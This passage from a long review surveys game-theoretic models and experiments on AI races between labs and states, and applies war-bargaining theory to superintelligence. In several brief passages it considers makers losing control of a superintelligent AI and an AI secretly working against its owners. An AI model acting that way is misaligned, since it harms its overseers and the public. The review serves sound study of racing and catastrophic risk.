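| Three labs, but arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

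The common rule is the research share that would be best for the three labs together. To explain why the labs don't choose it on their own, Gan calculated how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a lab would accept the delay. Gan measured danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up over time and equals about 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

Under the common rule, a month's delay only postpones the labs' profits, which lowers their value by 0.25% at Gan's discount rate. The labs accept the delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing lab that delays loses another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize, for a total loss of 2.75%. It also counts only its own third of the benefit, since the rest goes to its rivals. It therefore accepts the delay only if cumulative hazard falls by at least three times 2.75%, or about 0.083.

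Gan divided the 8.3% into 0.25 percentage points for postponed profits, 0.5 for ignoring the danger to rivals and 7.5 for the contest over the prize. This division overstates the contest's role, because the 7.5 is 2.5 multiplied by three, and the labs would not multiply by three if they counted the danger to their rivals.

The contest's share of the difference in the chance of catastrophe likewise depends on which motive is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. If each lab first counts all the harm that its own research could do, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the total difference. The average of the two orders is 65%. In a second version, in which full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69%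 if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, with an average of 44%.

Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, as the scenario assumed, which means these percentages don't measure real companies. The 7.5 points are what was needed to explain that speed after accounting for the other motives. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, produces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, though Gan argued that the chance in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

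The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If one lab adopted the common rule alone, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%. The improvement would be about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful about a credible commitment by one firm, because in their analysis its competitors slow down in response. In Gan's model, rivals can speed up if the prize is small relative to the rest of the business.

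If labs shared every discovery immediately, both motives would disappear, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would add to a danger that all of them faced equally. Labs would then slow to the pace set by the common rule. But labs would have reason to publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

### How people behave in a race

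Real people might be more cautious or more reckless than the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

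Players also earned a little in each round. If both chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. But choosing Unsafe raised the chance of a setback, which made a winning or tied player lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who chose Unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for a player who chose it less often.

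In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with a 10% chance of a setback, and expects about 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects about 7. Each player is therefore strongly tempted to be slightly less careful than the other, even though both lose badly if they keep giving in.

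The researchers recruited 471 people, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Players chose Unsafe in 64.0% of decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers added the 10% group later. Neither of the predictions they made before the experiment held. They had expected that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices.

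The results in the paper's title come from an exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler version that didn't separate players by their previous choices, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

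Models also differ on how the gap between leading and trailing competitors affects risk. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a wider gap always makes the race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. If the states are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

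Another important difference from an AI race is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it. Players took large risks for a prize even though they alone would be harmed. It is uncertain whether they would have been more careful if a setback had also hurt others, or less careful because they would have borne only part of the harm.

### Where the assumptions matter most

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes one winner, but AI companies can share a market, and the winner can share its gains. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added to this model a promise by every team to donate part of the prize to good causes if it wins. Losing is then less bad for a team, so the teams behave as though their enmity were lower. If each team pledges half the prize and considers donations only 20% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls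 from 1 to 0.56. With two teams, public information and μ = 1, this lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 45%.

The promise works only if the teams expect the winner to keep it, and Bova and colleagues acknowledged that a winner might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Gan also found that the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49% if arriving early helps half as much in winning the prize. That would be encouraging if AI remained an ordinary market, in which customers can switch to a better product later, but less so if an intelligence explosion lets the first company or state keep its lead.

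Safety work doesn't always slow a company down. Some of it makes products more competitive, because customers want AI systems that follow instructions and don't make expensive mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, and predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to invest considerably in guarding against many kinds of accident. But it also argues that the leading companies neglect research into rare catastrophes. A company can sell a more reliable coding assistant today, while a method for detecting whether a future system is secretly working against its owners may earn it nothing before the race is over.

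There is some evidence that developers face this trade-off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points to safety researchers who resigned from leading AI companies in 2024, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, because they were concerned that commercial deadlines were taking priority. Their complaints don't show how much any particular precaution would have slowed development. Better safety methods could also encourage companies to go faster. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every lab devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs increased the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, which left nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe fell to 54%, compared with 4% when the labs followed a common rule and devoted the same share to safety. Gan therefore expected the safety audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which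 sets no limit on speed, to leave the race about as fast as before.

*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that the teams know exactly how dangerous their AI is. When Manhattan Project physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would go ahead only if the chance was no more than about three in a million. The calculations came out slightly below that. Polborn called such precision "pure fantasy", because the real danger was that the physicists had used the wrong theory. An early hydrogen bomb test released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient was almost inert. If AI developers are similarly unsure of the danger and disagree about it, the most optimistic one has the least reason to slow down, and the others must then decide whether to keep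 up.

Finally, each team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses its safety level once and can't respond to the others. Real developers can watch one another for years and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms choose their speed repeatedly. In its model, two equally advanced firms may both pause while their AI is only slightly more capable than safety research can handle, and race once it is far more capable than that. But racing at full speed can also remain an equilibrium, even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

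## When does self-interest favour restraint?

People who want the United States to race China to superintelligence usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Several papers since 2024 argue that superintelligence would endanger whoever built it first. If so, the race would be a trust dilemma, in which neither side gains by racing when the other holds back.

### Why the winner might regret winning

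*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the two assumptions behind the case for racing and examines what else follows from them. The assumptions are that superintelligence would let the first state to build it defeat even a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

A nuclear-armed rival would then have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman saw only three ways for the leader to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing. The leader might hide its progress, but a project that needs enormous data centres and a lot of electricity is hard to hide. Or a rival might hold off because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that the leader had no time for safety. Better security against spies doesn't solve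 the problem, because rivals that can't keep up by stealing the leader's work have more reason to attack.

Even if the project survived, its makers could lose control of the AI. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. It would probably have to improve very quickly to gain such an advantage, or rivals would catch up. Its makers would then have little time to develop ways of controlling it.

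Even an obedient superintelligence could endanger the country that built it, because the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over that country's courts, legislature and voters as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman concluded that an American victory could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect. This gives citizens a good reason to oppose a race, but a leader who expected to control the AI might want that power.

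The argument is weaker for people who, like Fearon, doubt that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. But they also have less reason to race, since coming second would be less dangerous.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that reveals a dangerous ability doesn't help much if the developer would lose the race by stopping. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that researchers learn most from the most capable systems, and can use them as assistants, so slower AI progress would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that much of the necessary work is political. Faster AI progress does little to speed up legislation or negotiations between governments.

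They summarised their case by starting with a prisoner's dilemma and changing one payoff at a time. The table shows one state's payoff in each situation.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A joint race is more dangerous than it seems | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
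| Cooperation reduces the dangers | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma, but with a worse outcome if both sides race. In the third row, if the rival holds back, the state gets 3 whether or not it races, but if the rival races, the state does better by racing too. Racing is therefore never the worse choice, and restraint makes sense only if the state is certain that its rival will hold back. Only the last row is a trust dilemma, so the case for restraint depends on cooperation bringing benefits that a race can't, such as shared safety research and less risk of war.

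Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intended only the order of the payoffs to matter, not their exact sizes. They declined to say what a state should do if its rival was certain to race. They thought such certainty was unrealistic, partly because a state that races gives its rival a reason to race too.

### How much trust restraint requires

The sizes of the payoffs matter when a state is unsure what its rival will do. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is more than one ninth (about 11%). Katzke and Futerman argued that inspections could therefore prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

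In another example from the same paper, self-interest favours building superintelligence. Suppose the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it, because 10% is less than 20%. They would wait only if they were more than 90% sure that China would not build it. The results differ so much because joint restraint is worth five times as much as winning alone in the first example, while the second compares only the chances of the worst outcomes.

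*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, shows how the danger and the stakes combine. Let *W* be the value of winning safely, *D* the harm from a disaster, and *q* the chance that the winner loses control. If a rival wins safely, the loser loses *W*. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. A state that races alone can then expect

(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*.

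This is negative, and so worse than joint restraint, when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the game becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The essay was a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%. In this model, the threshold is 50% only if a disaster is as bad as victory is good.

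But passing the threshold isn't enough to make restraint wise. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is better only when *p* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a state needs to be completely certain that its rival will hold back when the chance of disaster is 10%, 63% sure when it is 15%, and 44% sure when it is 20%. A small suspicion could therefore end an agreement between governments that are only slightly above the threshold.

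### Four possible worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tried to work out how bad a disaster must be before a moratorium on superintelligence would serve two rival states. Each state chooses to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still build superintelligence first, but it is less likely to. The model has four main variables:

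- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, is how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. It runs from 0 to 1, like enmity.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is the harm from a disaster, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the result depend less on capability.

Roussel and colleagues described σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formula, however, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects which one wins.

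Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of disaster if a state that raced wins. They chose this figure after looking at several surveys, none of which gives it directly. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction were often around 5%, while 38% to 51% of researchers in a large survey thought there was at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

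Suppose two equally capable states face a winner's advantage of 1, with σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time, and its expected payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

This is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6. A joint pause is then an equilibrium. But if the rival is already racing, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning, and pausing is the better choice only when *C* is above about 8.9.

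These two thresholds separate three of the four worlds in the paper. Below 1.6, the states are in Preemption, where both race. From 1.6 to 8.9, they are in Trust, where a joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria. Above 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, where each prefers to pause whatever the other does. The formulas give these ranges of *C* for equally capable states:

| Winner's advantage | σ | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
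|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

A pause is easier to agree on when winning the race brings a smaller advantage, because losing is less frightening. It is also easier when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances.

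The fourth world, Subversion, requires a wide capability gap. If the frontrunner leads by 0.2, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, it would win about 62% of the time if it paused while the laggard raced, so it pauses once *C* is above about 1.4. The laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because the frontrunner's pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Between those values of *C*, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, and the chance of disaster is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

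The thresholds depend heavily on the 15% figure. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, a joint pause between two equally capable states could last only if *C* were at least 2.9, rather than 1.6. The model also makes a pause more attractive than some real moratoriums would be, because in the model one of the pausing states still gets a safe superintelligence. A government facing a ban with no end date might expect to get nothing from it.

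### When the danger is shared whatever one side does

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a simpler model for RAND, an American research organisation, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one, and if either accelerates, both receive lower payoffs to represent the extra danger.

For example, suppose developing AGI first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 40. Each country has a 50% chance of being first if both go at the same pace, but a country that accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline pace has a 70% chance. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of gaining the extra 60 by 20 percentage points, which is worth 12. If the shared loss is less than 12, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more than 12, they face a coordination game, which here is the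 same as a trust dilemma.

In the RAND model, a joint race remains an equilibrium however large the shared harm is. Once one country accelerates, both suffer that harm, so the other gains 12 by accelerating too and adds no further danger. Roussel and colleagues found that a state might pause even against a racing rival because it could still win and prevent the disaster. The RAND model leaves out that possibility. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether a careful winner could protect everyone from a reckless loser's AI.

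Abraham and colleagues also considered a version in which the countries compete over many rounds, earning returns from less advanced AI until one of them develops AGI. Suppose the shared cost in the example is 8, so accelerating alone brings a net gain of 4 when AGI arrives. If each country must keep the same pace throughout and there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, restraint lasts only if joint restraint earns a country at least 0.44 more per round than accelerating alone would. With a 50% chance, it must earn at least 4 more per round. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when both countries think AGI is close. It may fail even when they think AGI is further away, since a country that accelerates might well earn more from its AI in the meantime.

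Restraint is more likely if countries can respond to each other. Each might keep to the baseline pace as long as the other does, and accelerate permanently if the other breaks the agreement. When AGI is unlikely in any one round, this threat can work if both countries do better under joint restraint than in a joint race until AGI arrives. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, Root (2026) also found that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

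### Holding AI to the pace of safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models a race between two firms that can change speed at any moment. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. It sets a safety threshold, the most capable AI that firms can have without danger. Once the leading firm's AI passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk can grow as the AI gets further above the threshold.

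Pacing means advancing AI no faster than safety work can keep up. Whether firms do this depends on how much racing adds to their profits. In the model, a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's lowers them at a rate β. The firms care only about profits, so any restraint comes from self-interest.

Suppose α is 40% a year, β is 30% and *g* is one half. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. Suppose also that the risk jumps to a fixed level as soon as AI passes the threshold. If that risk is less than 5% a year, the extra growth outweighs the danger, and lasting restraint isn't an equilibrium.

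A firm whose rival is certain to race faces a different choice. If it is ahead and slows to the pace of safety research, it gives up half of its own 40% growth, while its rival's progress hurts it just as much as before. Slowing down is worth it only if the risk is more than 20% a year. Between 5% and 20%, pacing and racing are therefore both equilibria. Above 20%, pacing is an equilibrium but racing all the time is not. The general cutoffs are

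(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.

Everything between them is a trust dilemma. This range is widest when a rival's progress does the most harm, because a firm then has the most to lose by slowing down alone.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms that pace can grow more quickly. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 5% and 20% to 2% and 8%. Safety research can therefore make restraint more profitable as well as making AI less dangerous. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs that devoted more computing power to safety also raced faster.

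Even so, faster safety research may not remove the racing equilibrium. If the risk jumps as soon as AI passes the threshold, racing stops being an equilibrium when *g* is close enough to 1. But if the risk starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium at any *g* below 1. As safety research gets closer to the speed of AI progress, racing firms pull ahead of it more slowly, so the danger of racing shrinks along with its benefit.

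If firms in the example discount future profits at 15% a year, racing remains an equilibrium at every *g*, provided each year of full-speed progress beyond the threshold adds at most 2 percentage points to the annual risk.

### Why secret progress makes pacing harder

Companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which rivals can't see the capability. A firm that breaks an agreement can race throughout the delay before its rival notices. If *g* is one half and the delay is a year, the firm gains a lead equal to half a year of progress at full speed. Its rival can then start racing, but can't catch up if both go at full speed.

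With the growth rates and discount rate above, pacing fails whatever the delay if the fixed risk is below 5% a year. At about 6%, it can last only if the delay is no longer than about eight months. At about 10%, it can survive a delay of more than three years, and above 20% it can last with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, track their internal research, but this would help only if rivals learned what the evaluator found.

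*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that can't restart once they stop. When one firm stops, the other keeps advancing until it finds out. Fast monitoring limits this extra progress, so neither firm gains much by trying to outlast its rival, and both stop sooner.

These results differ from those of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which teams were safest when they knew least, because those teams couldn't respond to a rival's choices. When firms can respond, information lets them punish a firm that speeds up. Openness is therefore most useful when firms have agreed on a pace, and could be harmful if they are determined to race.

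### If one side doubts the danger

All of these models depend on how dangerous the players think AI is. The RAND model assumes that both countries judge the risks and benefits in the same way, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If the countries disagree, one that doubts the danger may be enough to start a race. In the essay's game, where a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a government that puts the chance of disaster at 2% will race whatever its rival does. A government that puts it at 15% would prefer a joint pause, but will race too if it knows its rival will.

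Several heads of AI companies take the danger seriously. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put its probability at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the chance is "not zero". Roussel and colleagues argued that concern was also spreading among governments and the public, citing a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and a declaration on AI risks signed by 28 countries. This evidence shows that many people are worried, but not that political leaders think a disaster would be several times worse than losing the race.

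Leaders who become more worried about AI may also become more eager to win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay quotes, argued that governments convinced of AI's power would also see that falling a few months behind could leave them behind permanently. He therefore expected any arms-control agreement to be extremely unstable. The threshold in the essay's formula depends only on the ratio of *D* to *W*, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

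Leaders may also value the outcomes differently from their country. A reader of the essay pointed out that an ageing leader might hope superintelligence would extend their life, which would give them a personal reason not to wait. Roussel and colleagues noted that American presidents face elections every four years and may put short-term success ahead of the country's long-term interests.

Katzke and Futerman's argument about war gives a government reason for restraint even if it is sure it can control superintelligence, because a rival that believes losing the race would be intolerable might attack it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. But a government that doubts both the danger of AI and its rival's willingness to fight would have little reason to slow down.

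## Why would intelligent agents fight when a bargain would suit both?

A war over the gains from superintelligence would destroy some of what both sides were fighting for, so some peaceful division should suit both better. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states so often fail to agree on such a division. Much of the later work on whether advanced AI systems would fight builds on his answer.

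### A division that both sides prefer to war

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 from the war whoever wins. A can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70, and B the rest, to a war. This is the bargaining range.

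If the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p* and the war costs the two sides *c*ᴀ and *c*ʙ, the range runs from

*p* − *c*ᴀ to *p* + *c*ʙ.

The width of the bargaining range is the sum of the two sides' costs of war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. A change in the odds shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. If A's chance of winning were 80%, for example, A would get between 70 and 90.

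Fearon therefore thought that several common explanations of war were incomplete. One is that a state attacks when it expects to gain more than it loses. But if A expects to gain from a war, B has a reason to avoid the war by offering A a better deal. Another is that no world government stops states from fighting. That explains why they can fight, but not why they choose an outcome that is worse for both. The conclusion that some bargain would suit both sides assumes that neither enjoys gambling on winning everything, and that they can divide the prize or compensate each other for it.

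### Secrets and bluffs

A and B may disagree about who would win. If A thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and B thinks it has a 65% chance, A wants at least 50 and B wants at least 55, which together exceed the whole prize. But two rational rivals could compare what they know and agree on an estimate, so Fearon looked for reasons why they might not.

In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have weakened its attack by explaining its plans. Russia refused to make serious concessions, and Japan went to war.

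Rivals can also hide how much they are willing to suffer. Suppose A and B are competing for resources worth 100 and agree that A has a 60% chance of winning a war. War would do 10 worth of damage to A, but A doesn't know whether it would do 10 or 30 to B. B would accept a demand for 70 in either case. It would accept a demand for 90 only if it expected 30 in damage, and otherwise it would fight, leaving A with an expected 50. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that the damage to B would be 30, demanding 90 brings A an average of 74, compared with a certain 70 from the smaller demand. A therefore makes the larger demand, even though it carries a 40% risk of war.

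B can't remove that risk by announcing its cost, because it would say 10 whether or not that was true. To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising its army, which may make war more likely. In July 1914, Russia warned that it would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect.

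### Promises that one side would break

Even rivals with no secrets may be unable to trust each other. Fearon compared them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to.

In the example with a prize of 100, suppose A's chance of winning is 75% if it strikes first and 45% if B does. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 65, and B will keep it only if A gets no more than 55. No division satisfies both, although an enforceable deal would still be better than war. Fearon doubted that this problem often causes wars by itself, since European states had lived in peace with the same weapons for years before 1914. He thought it more likely that the advantage of striking first narrows the bargaining range and makes other disputes harder to settle.

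Bargaining is also harder when the prize is itself a source of power. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some small Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, described Fearon's later finding that this kind of bargaining doesn't lead to war if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. War becomes a danger when the prize is something like a mountain pass, which shifts the balance suddenly when it changes hands. Rivals could transfer computer chips in small batches, but handing over the weights of a decisive AI model would be more like giving up the pass.

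Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. Fearon accepted that this could in principle cause a war, but he noted that rivals can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argued that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem. If A and B drew lots for the prize of 100 and A had a 60% chance of winning, A could expect 60 and B 40. Both would do better than in a war, from which they could expect 50 and 30, but the loser of the draw could still go to war afterwards. The same would be true of a lottery to decide who became the singleton, unless the loser had given up its means of resisting before the draw.

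### When power shifts quickly

Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war when striking first brings an advantage and when the prize is itself a source of power. Fearon modelled how such shifts can also lead a declining state to attack a rising rival.

Suppose a prize yields 1 in every period, and each side values a gain in the next period at 0.9 times the same gain now. The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. If a declining side and its rising rival fight now, each has a 50% chance of winning the entire stream. The declining side loses 1 in the fighting whether or not it wins, so it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

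If the declining side waits, it can get at most the full yield of 1 in this period. From the next period on, the rival will offer only just enough to prevent a war. If the rival's chance of winning has risen to 0.55 by then, the declining side could expect 0.45 × 10 − 1 = 3.5 from fighting, so the rival offers 3.5, which is worth 3.15 now. Waiting can therefore be worth as much as 4.15, and peace can hold.

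If the rival's chance of winning rises to 0.95, the declining side would lose more by fighting later than it could expect to win, so the rival no longer has to offer it anything. Waiting is then worth at most 1, which is less than fighting now is worth. Fighting now becomes the better choice once the rival's later chance of winning exceeds about 0.57.

Neither side has made a mistake. If the rival also loses 1 from war, both would do better by sharing the yield equally for ever, which would be worth 5 to each. But the rival would have no reason to keep sharing once it was strong. In this model, the declining side fights because it expects a poor share in peacetime, not because it expects an attack.

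In Fearon's model, the rival makes all the offers, so it keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. Powell found that, however the two sides bargain, they will fight if the amount the stronger side could secure by fighting rises by more than the total they would save by staying at peace. In the example, peace saves 2 because the stream is worth 10 and each side can expect 4 from a war. If the rival's chance of winning rises to 0.95, it can expect 8.5 from a later war, which is worth 7.65 now. The increase from 4 to 7.65 is greater than 2, so even the most generous promise the rival would have reason to keep is too small. By this test, war becomes unavoidable when the rival's chance of winning rises above about 0.77.

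The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. In Fearon's model, peace can survive when a rival's chance of winning a war rises from 0.5 to 0.95 over six periods instead of one, passing through 0.56, 0.63, 0.71, 0.79 and 0.88. The rival has to give up more than 90% of the yield in each of the first five periods, and very little after that.

The prospect of a very destructive war can also deter the declining side from attacking. Powell's results imply that if war destroys a share *d* of everything at stake, and both sides are very patient, the rival's chance of winning must jump by more than *d*/(1 − *d*) to cause a war. That threshold is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the value, and 100 points if it destroys half, so in the second case no shift is large enough.

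Fear of a rising rival contributed to the First World War. German leaders were willing to risk a general war partly because they expected Russia to become much stronger. But they also seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria do what it wanted with Serbia, so Fearon concluded that the fear of Russia's rise probably combined with other causes.

An arms race can make war attractive even if the balance of power never changes. Suppose two equal rivals each get 0.5 per period but have to spend 0.2 of it on weapons to deter the other. If 1 per period is worth 10 in total, peace is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to each. Now suppose a war would give each side an even chance of taking everything and no longer having to arm. If each side loses 1 in the fighting, war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each. Both would gain more by disarming together, but each would then be open to attack. Powell thought President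 Eisenhower had weighed a similar choice in 1953, when he worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war".

These models treat each state as a single agent. Powell also considered a divided state, whose ruling faction may start a war that is bad for the country if victory would help the faction stay in power. The other factions can't credibly promise to compensate it for what it would lose by settling peacefully. A small group in charge of a powerful AI project might have a similar reason to reject a deal that would benefit its country.

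### Why an intelligence explosion is an extreme case

If AI research ran ten times as fast, a rival could gain ten years of technology in the time governments take to negotiate a treaty. Its chance of winning a war might rise from even to overwhelming between one round of talks and the next, like a jump from 0.5 to 0.95 in the example.

An intelligence explosion would also increase the amount at stake, which makes it harder for the rising side to prevent war by making concessions in advance. Suppose the yield is 1 now and 10 in every later period, and the cost of war grows in proportion. In Fearon's model, a rise in the rising side's chance of winning to just 0.55 is then enough to start a war. Fighting now is worth 36.4 to the declining side and waiting is worth at most 32.5, because even the whole of the present yield can't make up for a slightly smaller share of the much larger later yields.

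Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examined how the United States might convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identified two reasons why such a promise would be hard to believe:

- A penalty that seems severe today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and more powerful.
- The country's aims might change, because different people came to power or because the same people became more ambitious as domination became possible.

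Patell and Guest were more hopeful about rivals that were unsure what the United States could or would do. Such rivals might doubt that AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States would get one, or that it would use that advantage to destroy them. They might also expect to catch up later. A promise that reduced their fear only a little might then prevent a war.

Uncertainty can also cause a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that governments can count planes and missiles much more easily than they can measure the strength of AI. Two governments might therefore both expect to win, especially if one had secretly hacked the other's computer systems. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argued that most of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so faster development could make the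 world more stable. Powell's argument suggests the opposite, because faster development would also make the shift in power more abrupt.

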